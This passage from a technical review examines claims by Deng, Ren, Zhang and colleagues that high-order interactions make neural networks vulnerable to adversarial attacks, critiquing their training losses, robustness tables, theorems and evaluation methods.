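The measurements so far come from networks that were already trained. They can show that high-order interactions change under attack, but not that a network with fewer of them would be harder to fool. Deng and colleagues tested this by training networks with losses that encourage or suppress interactions of chosen orders. They introduced these losses in their "representation bottleneck" paper, released in 2021 and published at ICLR in 2022, and extended the work in a December 2025 paper. In both papers, networks biased towards low orders were somewhat more robust than ordinary ones, and networks biased towards high orders were much less robust.

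### Why middle orders look weak

The losses grew out of a finding that middle-order interactions are usually weak. To compare orders, Deng and colleagues average the absolute value of I(m) over pairs and inputs, then divide by the mean of that average over all orders. The result, J(m), is 1 for an order of average strength. In nearly every network they measured, J(m) is high for orders below about 0.1n and above about 0.9n, and low around 0.5n. The conference paper reports this U-shaped curve in convolutional image networks and networks for tabular data. The 2025 paper reports it in vision transformers, language models such as BERT and networks that classify 3D objects. Deng and colleagues conclude that networks easily learn very simple and very complex interactions but few of intermediate complexity.

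Their explanation starts from the number of contexts. There are far more contexts of medium size than of very small or very large size, and if training pushes a pair's interaction in different directions in different contexts, the pushes cancel in the average. Assuming that these pushes average zero and are independent of one another, Deng and colleagues prove that the strength with which training acts on order m is proportional to

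(n − 1 − m) / √C(n − 2, m)

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. With ten columns in a table, this gives 9 at order 0, 0.6 at order 4 and 1 at order 8. With 256 image patches, however, it makes order 127 about 10³⁸ times weaker than order 0, which is nothing like the measured curves. Deng and colleagues therefore put a much smaller n into the formula, on the grounds that a network's features are highly redundant, and the curves then match. The independence assumption is probably at fault. Two random contexts that each contain half the patches share about half their members, so a network will treat them somewhat alike.

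J(m) is also high at both ends and low in the middle for a function that has learned nothing. Suppose each of the 1,024 masked versions of a ten-column input has an independent random score. A pair's interaction has the same typical size in every context. I(0) and I(8) each come from one context, but I(4) averages 70 contexts whose random signs mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1/√70, or 12%, of theirs. A low J(m) in the middle therefore doesn't show that pairs hardly interact there.

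### A loss built from two masked scores

To control the orders, Deng and colleagues compare the network's score on two masked versions of the same input:

Δu(r₁, r₂) = average over S₁ ⊂ S₂ of [ v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁) ]

Here S₁ contains a share r₁ of the n regions, and S₂ adds enough other regions to S₁ to reach a share r₂. In the earlier notation, where V(s) is the mean score with s random regions visible, this is V(r₂n) − (r₂/r₁) · V(r₁n).

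The factor r₂/r₁ makes the effects of single regions cancel. For a row of ten columns with r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1, the formula takes the score of the complete row and subtracts 10/7 of the mean score with seven columns visible. The table applies the formula to four simple classifiers, each of which scores 0 when the row is fully masked and 10 when it is complete.

| Classifier | Mean score with 7 columns visible | Δu |
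|---|---|---|
| Each column adds 1 | 7 | 0 |
| AND of two columns | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| AND of all ten columns | 0 | 10 |
| OR of all ten columns | 10 | −4.29 |

Δu is zero for the additive classifier because its evidence grows in proportion to the number of visible columns. Δu is positive when the evidence arrives late and negative when it arrives early.

The program calculates Δu separately for each class and converts the values to probabilities with the softmax formula. The encouraging loss, L⁺(r₁, r₂), is small when these probabilities favour the correct class, so it trains the network to classify by Δu. The suppressing loss, L⁻(r₁, r₂), is small when all classes are about equally likely, so it trains the network to make Δu useless. The complete training loss is

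classification loss + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two additions. Both use raw class scores, which avoids the false interactions that probabilities can create.

### Which orders the suppressing loss acts on

Deng and colleagues prove that Δu is a weighted sum of multi-order interactions, apart from a term for the fully masked score. For orders up to r₁n − 2 the weight is (r₂/r₁ − 1)(m + 1)/(n(n − 1)). Between there and r₂n − 2 it is (r₂n − m − 1)/(n(n − 1)), and above that it is zero. These are the weights for n = 10, r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1, multiplied by 90 to make them readable:

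| Order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × 90 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.71 | 2.14 | 2.57 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

This setting is meant to suppress orders from 0.7n upwards, here orders 7 and 8, but they carry only 3 of the 15 units of weight. Order 3 has more weight than order 8, the highest order. The result is slightly better with many regions, where the share of weight above r₁n rises to 30%. Under the 2025 paper's own theorem, most of the weight falls on interactions that the two masked inputs have in common, although the paper describes the subtraction as cancelling all of them.

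The first table also supports the conclusion that L⁻, with these settings, is closer to a general penalty on interactions than to a penalty on complex ones. An AND of two columns is the smallest possible interaction, yet its Δu is a third of that of an AND of all ten, and a network can bring either value to zero by becoming additive.

A network can also satisfy the loss without becoming additive, because the loss constrains only how the score with seven columns compares with the complete score. For example, if the average interaction is 3 at order 8 and −1 at order 6, their contributions are 3 × 1 = 3 and −1 × 3 = −3, which cancel.

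The measured effect is more selective than the weights suggest. When Deng and colleagues trained the image network AlexNet with various settings and then measured J(m), L⁻ mainly reduced it at orders between r₁n and r₂n, and L⁺ mainly raised it there. Larger values of λ strengthened both effects. Deng and colleagues noticed this selectivity but do not explain why the lower orders changed less. J(m) is a relative measure, so a lower value at high orders can come from stronger interactions at other orders, but the balance between orders clearly moved in the intended direction.

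### Robust accuracy on two tables

Deng and colleagues tested robustness on two public tabular datasets, each with two classes. The Census task is to predict a person's income bracket from 12 features, and the Commercial task is to recognise advertisements from 10 features of a television news segment. They trained fully connected networks of five and eight layers, MLP-5 and MLP-8, in four versions: normal, low-order, middle-order and high-order. They attacked each network using untargeted PGD with a step size of 0.01, running 100 steps with an epsilon of 0.6 on Census and 50 steps with an epsilon of 0.2 on Commercial. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

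| Network | Census, MLP-5 | Census, MLP-8 | Commercial, MLP-5 | Commercial, MLP-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

Favouring low orders gained about 3 to 5 points, and favouring high orders lost 5 to 37. The ranking is unlikely to be chance, because it is the same in all four columns. But the gains are small and the table gives only one figure per network, so repeated training runs would help.

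The middle-order networks fit the explanation badly. In the 2025 plots, their interactions peak between 0.3n and 0.7n, which probably leaves a smaller share for high orders than in a normal network. If high-order interactions were the main source of vulnerability, these networks should be more robust than normal ones. Instead they were less robust, losing more than 20 points on Census and about 3 on Commercial. Deng and colleagues accurately describe both middle-order and normal networks as lying between the extremes, but don't mention this reversal.

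All sixteen networks also score below 50%. With two classes, a classifier that always gives the more common answer is right at least half the time, and no perturbation can change its answer. The conference paper doesn't explain how the columns were scaled, so it is hard to judge how large a change of 0.6 is. For a column such as occupation, it is unclear what a small change would mean. Results at several smaller values of epsilon would show whether the low-order networks keep their lead under weaker attacks.

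### Two descriptions of the same networks

The sixteen figures are identical in the two papers, but the descriptions of the training are different:

| Network | Conference paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order | L⁺(0, 0.5) and L⁻(0.6, 1), both with λ = 10 | L⁻(0.7, 1) with λ = 1 |
| Middle-order | L⁺(0.3, 0.7) with λ = 10 | L⁺(0.3, 0.7) with λ = 1 |
| High-order | L⁺(0.6, 1) and L⁻(0, 0.5), both with λ = 1 | L⁻(0, 0.5) with λ = 1 |

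Two separate sets of networks would be unlikely to produce sixteen figures that match to the second decimal, so both papers presumably report results from the same networks. The conference paper's description is more likely to be right because it refers specifically to the attack experiment, whereas the 2025 paper gives one general procedure for all its comparisons.

The difference matters because of the settings in which r₁ is 0. The formula for Δu divides by r₁, so it doesn't work there. An appendix to the conference paper replaces it with the average of v(S₂) minus v(∅). But this version subtracts nothing to remove the effects of single columns. With ten columns and r₂ = 0.5, it equals

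5 × (average single-column effect) + 4 · I(0) + 3 · I(1) + 2 · I(2) + 1 · I(3)

where I(m) is now the average over pairs.

In practice, L⁺(0, 0.5) trains a network to give the right answer when half the columns are masked. According to the conference paper, the low-order networks were trained with this term at ten times the weight of the ordinary classification loss. The term resembles dropout on the input, which Ren and colleagues had applied to images already under attack, and it may encourage a network to draw evidence from more columns. That could explain a gain of 3 to 5 points regardless of any change in the high-order interactions. Training one set of networks with L⁺(0, 0.5) alone and another with L⁻(0.6, 1) alone would separate the two effects.

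For the high-order networks, L⁻(0, 0.5) does the reverse by training the network to learn nothing from half the columns, even a column that predicts the answer well by itself. This suppresses single-column effects along with low-order interactions.

This suggests that robustness may depend on how much of its score a network builds from single columns, rather than on the order of the interactions that make up the rest. The low-order training encourages single-column effects, normal training neither encourages nor penalises them, the middle-order training rewards a signal in which they cancel out, and the high-order training penalises them. Robust accuracy falls in exactly that sequence in every column of the results table, including for the middle-order networks, whose position the original explanation can't account for. On this reading, interactions of every order would be linked to lower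 robustness, not just high-order ones. J(m) can't distinguish between the two explanations because it excludes single-column effects. With only 10 or 12 columns, it would be easy to measure what share of each network's score comes from those effects.

### Accuracy and fitting

A network that makes more mistakes on clean inputs will usually have lower robust accuracy too, so comparing the networks' robust accuracy requires knowing their clean accuracy. Neither paper gives clean accuracy figures for the two tables. The 2025 paper says the four kinds of network ended up with similar test accuracy, and the conference paper puts the differences within about one point.

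Deng and colleagues trained AlexNet and two VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Here the low-order networks used only L⁻(0.7, 1), and the high-order networks used only L⁻(0, 0.5). The table gives AlexNet's results, with accuracy from the conference paper and losses from the 2025 paper. The gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Training loss | Gap | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Training loss | Gap |
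|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 86.97% | 0.093 | 0.384 | 58.68% | 0.188 | 1.66 |
| Normal | 88.52% | 0.004 | 0.580 | 56.00% | 0.016 | 2.76 |
| High-order | 88.68% | 0.004 | 0.761 | 56.12% | 0.027 | 2.88 |

The bias towards low-order interactions lowered AlexNet's clean accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. For the VGG networks, the changes ranged from a 0.9-point drop to a 2.5-point rise. Suppressing high-order interactions therefore does little harm to clean accuracy compared with adversarial training, which lowered it by 8 points in Mądry and colleagues' work.

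Deng and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, with low-order networks fitting the training data less closely but generalising better, and high-order networks doing the opposite. The losses support the claim about low-order networks. Support for the claim about high-order networks is weaker, because they fit the training images no better than normal networks do, and fit Tiny-ImageNet slightly worse. Better evidence comes from an eight-layer network trained on the Commercial tabular dataset, where the high-order version reached almost perfect training accuracy while its validation loss rose.

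The smaller gap of the low-order networks needs careful interpretation, because loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. A network that makes the same mistakes less confidently has a lower test loss, and L⁻ directly penalises confident predictions made from one part of the score. On CIFAR-10, the low-order AlexNet had the smallest gap but was less accurate than the normal one.

The same papers tested whether high-order image networks make more use of an object's overall structure. They masked either random patches, which breaks up the object, or patches around the edge, which leaves the centre intact. High-order networks did much better with edge masking than with random masking, while low-order networks showed little difference. Deng and colleagues take this to mean that high orders encode global structure, but part of the difference is a direct result of the training. L⁻(0, 0.5)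 had trained the high-order networks to be uncertain when half the patches are missing at random, which is almost the same condition as the random-masking test.

### What a sound test of a defense needs

Robust accuracy under a single attack is an upper limit, because a better attack may fool the network on more inputs. The high-order MLP-8 on Census is fragile, since PGD found adversarial examples for nearly every row. The low-order network's robust accuracy was 44.65%, which means only that PGD failed on that share of the rows.

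An attack can fail because of gradient masking, in which a network has no useful gradient for the attacker to follow although adversarial examples exist nearby. This can happen when the network is extremely confident. If the raw score of the correct class is 110 points higher than that of the wrong class, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. An attack on the difference between the two raw scores would still have a direction to follow.

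Gradient masking has made many evaluations unreliable. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many well-regarded models did considerably worse against it. A training loss can also cause masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, cites evidence that some settings of TRADES, an established robust training method, mask gradients and make networks look more robust than they are.

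Several checks can expose the problem. One is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel completely should always succeed, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of ballot classifiers, a ResNet-20 kept 16% robust accuracy under a many-step attack with no effective limit, which means that the attack was failing. Another check is to run the attack for more steps. When *MemLoss* (2025) raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 500, robust accuracy only fell from 52.23% to 52.10%, so the network's measured robustness was not due to a shortage of steps. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the calculated gradient with the measured change in loss when the input is moved slightly in random directions. If the two disagree, the gradient is misleading.

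These checks don't replace an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defense. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked defenses that compress an image before classifying it. One defense held up well against attacks that computed the gradient through the compression step, but failed against attacks that used a substitute for that gradient or didn't use the target's gradients at all.

Deng and colleagues' networks have no such added component, so PGD on the ordinary loss is a reasonable first attack. Overconfidence could still mask gradients, but it would more likely make the normal networks look more robust than they are, because the low-order networks fit their training data less tightly. The benefit of suppressing high-order interactions would then be larger than it appears. The papers report no results from other attacks, more steps or repeated random starts that would settle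 whether masking occurred.

The datasets have so few columns that it would be easy to check robustness without gradients. An attacker can move every column up or down by the full epsilon and try all the combinations, 1,024 per row for Commercial and 4,096 for Census. This could miss adversarial examples that require smaller moves, but any row where it fooled the network and PGD didn't would show that PGD had overstated the network's robustness. A full test would add AutoAttack, clean accuracy, a range of epsilons, several training runs and the control with masked columns.

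### The missing test on images

Most claims about high-order interactions concern photographs, but both robustness experiments used tabular data with 10 or 12 columns. Deng and colleagues had already trained low-order and high-order networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they report only those networks' clean accuracy, fitting and structure.

In an appendix to the conference paper, they compared normally trained networks' interactions on clean and adversarial photographs from ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, as Ren and colleagues had, and again found that attacks mainly changed high-order interactions. The comparison has the same main weakness as the earlier one, because small contexts still contain little of the perturbation. They also write there that the order of interactions "does not fully determine" robustness. For example, adversarial training also makes a network's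 interactions harder to disturb. The 2025 paper makes the stronger claim that vulnerability "primarily stems from high-order interactions", although its robustness figures are the same.

By late 2026, no other group seems to have published an experiment that suppresses high-order interactions in image networks and then attacks those networks. The nearest work penalises curvature. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), training a network to have a less curved loss around each image can make it about as robust as adversarial training does. Curvature includes the joint effects of small changes to two pixels while the rest of the image is visible, which are somewhat like the highest-order interactions. But it also includes the curvature in each pixel alone, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between orders.

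Another approach is to build the limit into the network. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks such as BagNet, in which each feature depends on a small part of the image, as little as 17 by 17 pixels. Such a feature can't combine distant parts of the image, yet BagNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is about the same as AlexNet's. PatchGuard is designed to resist an attacker who can change one small area arbitrarily, so its success is little evidence of robustness to faint perturbations spread over the whole image. Attacking BagNet with PGD would be informative, although the linear explanation of 2014 gives no reason to expect BagNet to resist the attack, because small shifts in many local features can add up.

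Other papers have used the measure for different purposes. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) ran Deng and colleagues' code on networks for 100 ImageNet classes to study whether pretraining on partly masked images strengthens middle-order interactions. *MogaNet* also aims to strengthen middle orders, by combining filters of three ranges, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% with a single type of filter to 78.0%. It repeats the claim that high-order interactions are vulnerable and attributes the robustness of vision transformers to low-order ones. In the 2022 attacks on Swin-T, that robustness almost disappeared at an epsilon of 1/255.

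The missing experiment would not take much time or computing power. Deng and colleagues have released their code, and training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the suppressing loss took them about 1.3 hours on one graphics card, compared with about half an hour for ordinary training.

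## Whether complex combinations must be more fragile

The case against high-order interactions depends partly on a theoretical argument that large combinations are fragile by nature, because there is no test that attacks image networks trained to avoid such interactions. Suppose a score is the product of k inputs, all equal to 1, and an attacker lowers each input by 5%. With k = 2, the score falls by 9.75%, because 0.95² = 0.9025. With k = 20, it falls by 64%. The small losses compound, so a pattern that needs many parts at once should weaken more when all of them change slightly.

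### Products and other patterns

A product is only one way to combine inputs, and masking can't tell it apart from others, because it never changes an input only slightly. With a baseline of 0, six simple scores, each equal to 1 when all inputs are 1, show how little the interaction measures reveal about small changes:

| Score | Largest pattern size | Fall when every input drops by 5% |
|---|---|---|
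| Average of 20 inputs | 1 | 5% |
| 20th power of one input | 1 | 64% |
| Product of 2 inputs | 2 | 9.75% |
| Product of 20 inputs | 20 | 64% |
| Smallest of 20 inputs | 20 | 5% |
| 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₂₀) | 20 | almost 0 |

The product of 20 inputs and the smallest of 20 inputs have identical masked scores, 1 if every input is visible and 0 otherwise, so all their interactions are identical too. But the product falls about 13 times as far as the smallest input. The 20th power of one input has no interactions and falls as far as the product. A smooth version of a logical OR has large interactions of every order up to 20, but it hardly moves, because any one input is enough to keep it high.

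Larger patterns needn't be more fragile, because fragility depends on how steeply the score changes near the input. Trained networks may still compute most of their large patterns in a way that resembles a product, but confirming this would require experiments.

A weighted sum can also lose a large share of its value when its inputs change slightly. For example, if 20 inputs all equal 1, and eleven have a weight of 1 while the other nine have a weight of −1, the score is 2. An attacker who lowers the eleven by 5% and raises the nine by 5% reduces the score by 20 × 0.05 = 1, or half. The share is large because most of the terms in the original sum cancel, while all 20 changes lower the score.

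### The mutual-information proposition

Ren and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they "discover and partially prove" that attacks mainly affect high-order interactions. The partial proof concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Let v(S) be the average entropy of the network's answer Y, over many images, when only the regions in S are visible. The interaction of regions i and j in a context S then combines four entropies. Grouping them in pairs gives

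I(m) = average over S of [ MI(Xᵢ; Y | X_S) − MI(Xᵢ; Y | X_S, Xⱼ) ]

where MI(Xᵢ; Y | X_S) is the mutual information, meaning how much region i reduces the uncertainty about the answer when S is already visible. The difference in brackets is the information about the answer that i and j share. If two regions are copies of each other and either one settles an even choice, i provides 1 bit without j and nothing with it, so the interaction is 1 bit. If the answer depends on whether two independent regions match, neither provides any information alone, and the interaction is −1 bit.

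The equation is correct, but it contains no perturbation and holds for both robust and fragile classifiers. Ren and colleagues base their conclusion about attacks on larger contexts containing more perturbation, but that conclusion does not always follow. Suppose the whole score consists of one pattern of two regions. The interaction between those regions does not depend on any others, so an attack changes it by the same amount at every order.

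Entropy is also a poor substitute for the score that an attacker tries to lower. If an attack turns 99% confidence in "cat" into 99% confidence in "dog", the entropy may not change. Ren and colleagues used the log probability of the correct class in their experiments instead, and they argue that it roughly rises as entropy falls. This seems reasonable as more of a clean photograph becomes visible, but under attack, growing confidence in a wrong answer lowers both the log probability and the entropy.

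### How noise affects patterns of different sizes

A later theorem from Zhang's group does include a perturbation. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) study how Harsanyi dividends vary when random noise is added to the input. They set each input variable's baseline at a fixed distance τ from its actual value, towards its average. They then expand the score around the baseline as a Taylor series and keep only the simplest term for each pattern. This turns a pattern of size k into a product of k factors, each equal to 0 at the baseline and 1 at the original value.

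Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes each factor from 1 to 1 + εᵢ/τ, where εᵢ is the noise in that input. The average of each squared factor is 1 + (σ/τ)². Because the factors are independent, these averages multiply, and the variance of the pattern's effect is

Var = U² · [ (1 + (σ/τ)²)^k − 1 ]

where U is the effect without noise. With noise a tenth as large as τ, the formula gives:

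| Pattern size k | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, as a multiple of U² | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.105 | 0.220 | 1.70 |

This growth is close to linear for patterns of up to about 20 regions and exponential for very large ones, although Ren and colleagues describe it as exponential. A pattern of ten regions has about ten times the variance of a single region, so its typical disturbance is only about three times as large.

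The theorem assumes the product form that makes large patterns fragile. A further theorem allows higher powers of each input, but it compares a pattern only with extensions that keep the same powers on the inputs they share, so a steep response to one input could still be more fragile than a combination of many. For example, if the noise is 5% of τ, the 20th power of a single factor varies about eight times as much as the product of 20 factors, because independent errors partly cancel in the product.

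The theorem's Taylor expansion also needs a smooth function, but the paper describes networks built from linear and ReLU layers, whose raw scores are piecewise linear. With two classes, as in both of the paper's tabular datasets, the log odds are piecewise linear too. Within each piece, the derivatives that represent joint effects are all zero, so an expansion around the baseline would predict no interactions. The measured interactions come from crossing between pieces, which the theorem doesn't describe.

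In their experiments, Ren and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to table rows and images. The average variance of the dividends did rise exponentially with pattern size. Relative stability, which they measured as the mean effect divided by its variance, was lower for larger patterns. But that ratio depends on the scale of the effect. Doubling a pattern's strength doubles its mean and quadruples its variance, which halves its apparent stability.

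### Bayesian networks and the one attack test

The theorem was meant to explain Bayesian neural networks. In the ones in this study, each weight has a Gaussian distribution instead of the single value it has in an ordinary network. To classify an input, the program draws several sets of weights and averages their predictions. Ren and colleagues found that they could closely imitate these random weights by adding noise to the inputs and early layers of an ordinary network. They argue that training should give large patterns less strength because noise disturbs them most.

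Their proof of this last step treats different patterns as statistically independent, on the grounds that patterns usually overlap little. In a table with ten columns, however, any two patterns of seven columns share at least four columns.

They compared Bayesian and ordinary networks in three ways, and the Bayesian ones had weaker high-order dividends each time. In two of the comparisons, they built one network directly from the other's trained weights by removing or adding randomness, so those results show how averaging over random weights affects a finished network. Only the third comparison, in which they trained both networks to the same training accuracy, tests what training itself tends to produce.

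An appendix reports the paper's only new test against attacks. Ren and colleagues trained an eight-layer Bayesian network on each of the two tabular datasets, Census and television news, and built an ordinary network from its average weights. They attacked both networks with 20 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.1. On Census, robust accuracy was 77.51% for the Bayesian network and 75.22% for the ordinary one. On the news data, it was 53.54% and 50.54%, respectively.

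These gains of 2 to 3 points may be unrelated to large patterns. Averaging several predictions can improve accuracy on unattacked inputs, and the appendix doesn't report that accuracy for comparison. Random weights also hinder the attacker, because a gradient computed with one set of weights is only partly accurate for the next set. An attacker can compensate by averaging gradients over many sets, but the description of the experiment doesn't mention this.

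Another appendix shows that the effects of large patterns differ more between training and test data than those of small ones. For each pattern, Ren and colleagues compared its average effect on training rows with its average effect on test rows of the same class. The similarity fell from 0.80 for single columns to 0.38 for patterns of nine columns on Census, and from 0.82 to 0.15 on the news data.

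This result is a problem for the claim that large patterns are the main weakness. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in perturbations help classify new photographs, so they generalise. Patterns that don't generalise look more like the bugs that Crawford and colleagues described, which explain very few attacks at the usual strength. Photographs may differ from tables in this respect, but the two lines of evidence are hard to reconcile.

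### Sensitivity of Boolean functions

Computer science has a precise result that resembles the theoretical argument. A Boolean function of this kind takes n inputs, each either 1 or −1, and outputs 1 or −1. Its sensitivity at a given input is the number of single flips that would change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, where the parity of a set of inputs is their product. If w(U) is the weight of the parity of set U, then

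average sensitivity = Σ over U of |U| · w(U)²

The squared weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the sizes of the parities. A function that copies one input has an average sensitivity of 1, and the parity of ten inputs has one of 10. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) uses this connection to explain why transformers, the type of network behind language models, struggle with some functions. Noise compounds here as it does in the product. If each input flips with 5% probability, a parity of k inputs keeps on average 0.9^k of its value, which is 81% for two inputs and 12% for 20.

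The parallel works for parities but not for the AND patterns that dividends describe. An AND of ten inputs has one dividend, of size ten. Yet flipping one input changes the output only if the other nine are all present, which happens for 1 in 512 combinations. Its average sensitivity is therefore 10/512, or about 0.02, far below that of a function that copies one input. The AND is highly sensitive only when all ten inputs are present, because flipping any of them then changes the output. An attacker cares about this case because the photograph contains the complete pattern, but the case has little effect on an average over all inputs.

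Several papers use sensitivity to study what transformers learn. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats it as a counterpart of smoothness for functions with discrete inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, on long enough inputs, almost every randomly initialised transformer has at least one input at which no single flip changes the output. It predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn to copy the first input bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Copying involves no interactions, so a function can have only small patterns and still be hard to learn because of its sensitivity.

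Low sensitivity is most clearly linked to robustness against random errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines networks that must predict a function's correct output from inputs with randomly flipped bits. For random functions of enough inputs, the best possible predictor is, on average, less sensitive than the function. A preference for low sensitivity can therefore suit noisy data while preventing the network from learning the true function. In tests on 3,200 randomly generated functions, transformers tended to do worse at learning the true function as the gap in sensitivity between it and the best predictor grew.

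Flipping a Boolean input changes it completely, whereas a faint perturbation changes every pixel a little. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues more generally that average sensitivity is difficult to extend to the real-valued functions used in deep learning. The Boolean results therefore make it plausible that networks that avoid large parities handle noise better, but don't show that such networks resist attacks.

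### Random noise and worst-case changes

The theorem on dividends has the same limitation. As in the linear classifier, random changes largely cancel while an attacker's changes add up, and this difference can reverse the ranking of two scores.

A product of inputs can be more sensitive than a weighted sum to random noise but less sensitive to an attack. One example is a product of four inputs, all equal to 1, and a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs whose weights are 0.001 or −0.001. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each input typically changes the product by 0.10 and the sum by 0.005. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.05 can lower the product by 0.19 and the sum by 0.5. Measurements under random noise therefore can't establish that interactions are the weaker part of a network's score under attack.

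### How dividends magnify small irregularities

A further objection is that a network can appear to contain strong patterns involving many regions when its masked scores deviate only slightly from a simple rule. The dividend for a set of k regions adds and subtracts 2^k masked scores. Suppose each score includes a small irregularity, independent of the others and typically 1% of the full output. Together, these irregularities typically shift the dividend for a set of 10 regions by about √1,024 = 32 times that amount, or 32% of the full output. For a set of 20 regions, the typical shift is about ten times the full output.

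The variance from such irregularities doubles with each added region, so it grows exponentially from the smallest patterns onwards. This may explain why the measured variance of the dividends rose exponentially in the noise experiments, even though the theorem predicts nearly linear growth over ten columns. In a real network, the shifts aren't fully independent because all the masked versions come from the same noisy input. The growth should therefore be slower than doubling. A control could apply the same noise to a function that contains only small patterns plus slight irregularities. If its large dividends also varied the most, the noise experiments wouldn't show that networks contain fragile complex patterns.

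Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that a small error in a network's output can greatly affect the interactions, especially the high-order ones. To correct for this, their program can adjust each masked score by up to 1% of the difference between the scores for the complete and fully masked inputs. It chooses the adjustments that minimize the total size of the interactions. They credit the method to a 2023 paper by Li and Zhang.

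The correction should remove many spurious patterns, but it also shows that the data determine large patterns only loosely. Zhang and colleagues split each score between AND and OR patterns, so half of each adjustment goes to the AND part. For a pattern of ten words, 1,024 adjustments, each half a percent of the difference between the complete and masked scores, could together change the AND effect by about five times that difference. The preference for small totals therefore strongly affects whether a large pattern remains.

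In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models the same multiple-choice questions with slight changes in format, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and found that large patterns changed the most. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of its strong interactions reversed sign or changed considerably in size.

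Qin and colleagues conclude that a stable answer can hide unstable reasoning in the model. Their instability score is 0 for two identical effects and 2 for effects with opposite signs, and the models averaged between 1.27 and 1.75. Two unrelated effects with random signs would score about 1.5 if their sizes followed an exponential distribution, so many of the strong patterns changed almost as much as unrelated effects would differ. But this could also happen if the calculation magnified slight shifts in the masked scores, and the extraction method they describe doesn't correct for small errors. Larger models and models with further training were more stable, but mainly in their small patterns, as one would expect if magnified irregularities dominated the large ones.

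This objection applies to the later claims about dividends, including the noise experiments on Bayesian networks. It doesn't apply in the same way to the 2021 attack measurements, which used the multi-order interaction I(m). I(m) combines only four masked scores in each context, whatever the order, so small irregularities don't build up as the context grows.

### Vulnerable models with few or no interactions

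The vulnerable linear classifier with 10,000 pixels has no interactions in its score, but it may seem too simple for a fair comparison. Generalized additive models are more flexible. They apply a separate function to each input and add up the results, and each function can be as curved or irregular as the data require.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) studies a model of this kind. A decision stump outputs one of two values, depending on whether a single input is above or below a threshold. Boosting adds the outputs of many stumps to get a score. Because each stump uses only one input, the score has no interactions of any order, but it can jump sharply at a threshold.

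Suppose the model has 50 columns with one stump each. Each stump adds 1 to the correct class's lead when its input is above a threshold and subtracts 1 when the input is below it. For one row of data, 40 stumps add 1 and ten subtract 1, so the correct class leads by 30. If 20 of the 40 helpful inputs lie within epsilon of their thresholds, an attacker can push all 20 across. Each crossing lowers the lead by 2 regardless of the values in the other columns, so the correct class ends up 10 points behind.

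The lack of interactions does make such a model easier to check. The most harmful change to one column doesn't depend on the others, so a program can find it for each column in turn and add up the results:

worst lead = Σ over i of [ lowest contribution of input i within epsilon ]

The model resists every permitted attack on a row if this total is positive, but at least one succeeds if it is negative. The 2019 paper uses this total to calculate the exact robust error on a test set, which PGD can only estimate, and to train stumps against the worst case. So an additive model can be fragile or fairly robust, depending on how its training handles inputs near the thresholds.

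BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019 and *PatchGuard* later used, is closer to an ordinary image network. It keeps the structure of ResNet-50 but replaces 3 by 3 pixel filters with 1 by 1 filters. It adds up the evidence from small overlapping windows, much as a simple text classifier counts words, ignoring their order.

Pixels in the same window can still interact in complicated ways, so BagNet isn't an additive model of pixels. But pixels that never share a window have no joint effect on its raw scores. On the grid of 256 patches used in the 2021 experiments, a window of 17 pixels can touch at most nine patches, so no joint effect on those scores can involve more than nine. The missing PGD attack on BagNet would therefore test whether vulnerability requires combinations that span the picture.

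Defenses built on BagNet deal only with visible patches. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps about 5% of the possible 17-pixel windows in a photograph 224 pixels wide, so it can change the prediction only by producing extreme evidence in a few windows. PatchGuard++, an extension of *PatchGuard*, tries to detect such an attack by masking different groups of features in turn and checking whether the predictions agree.

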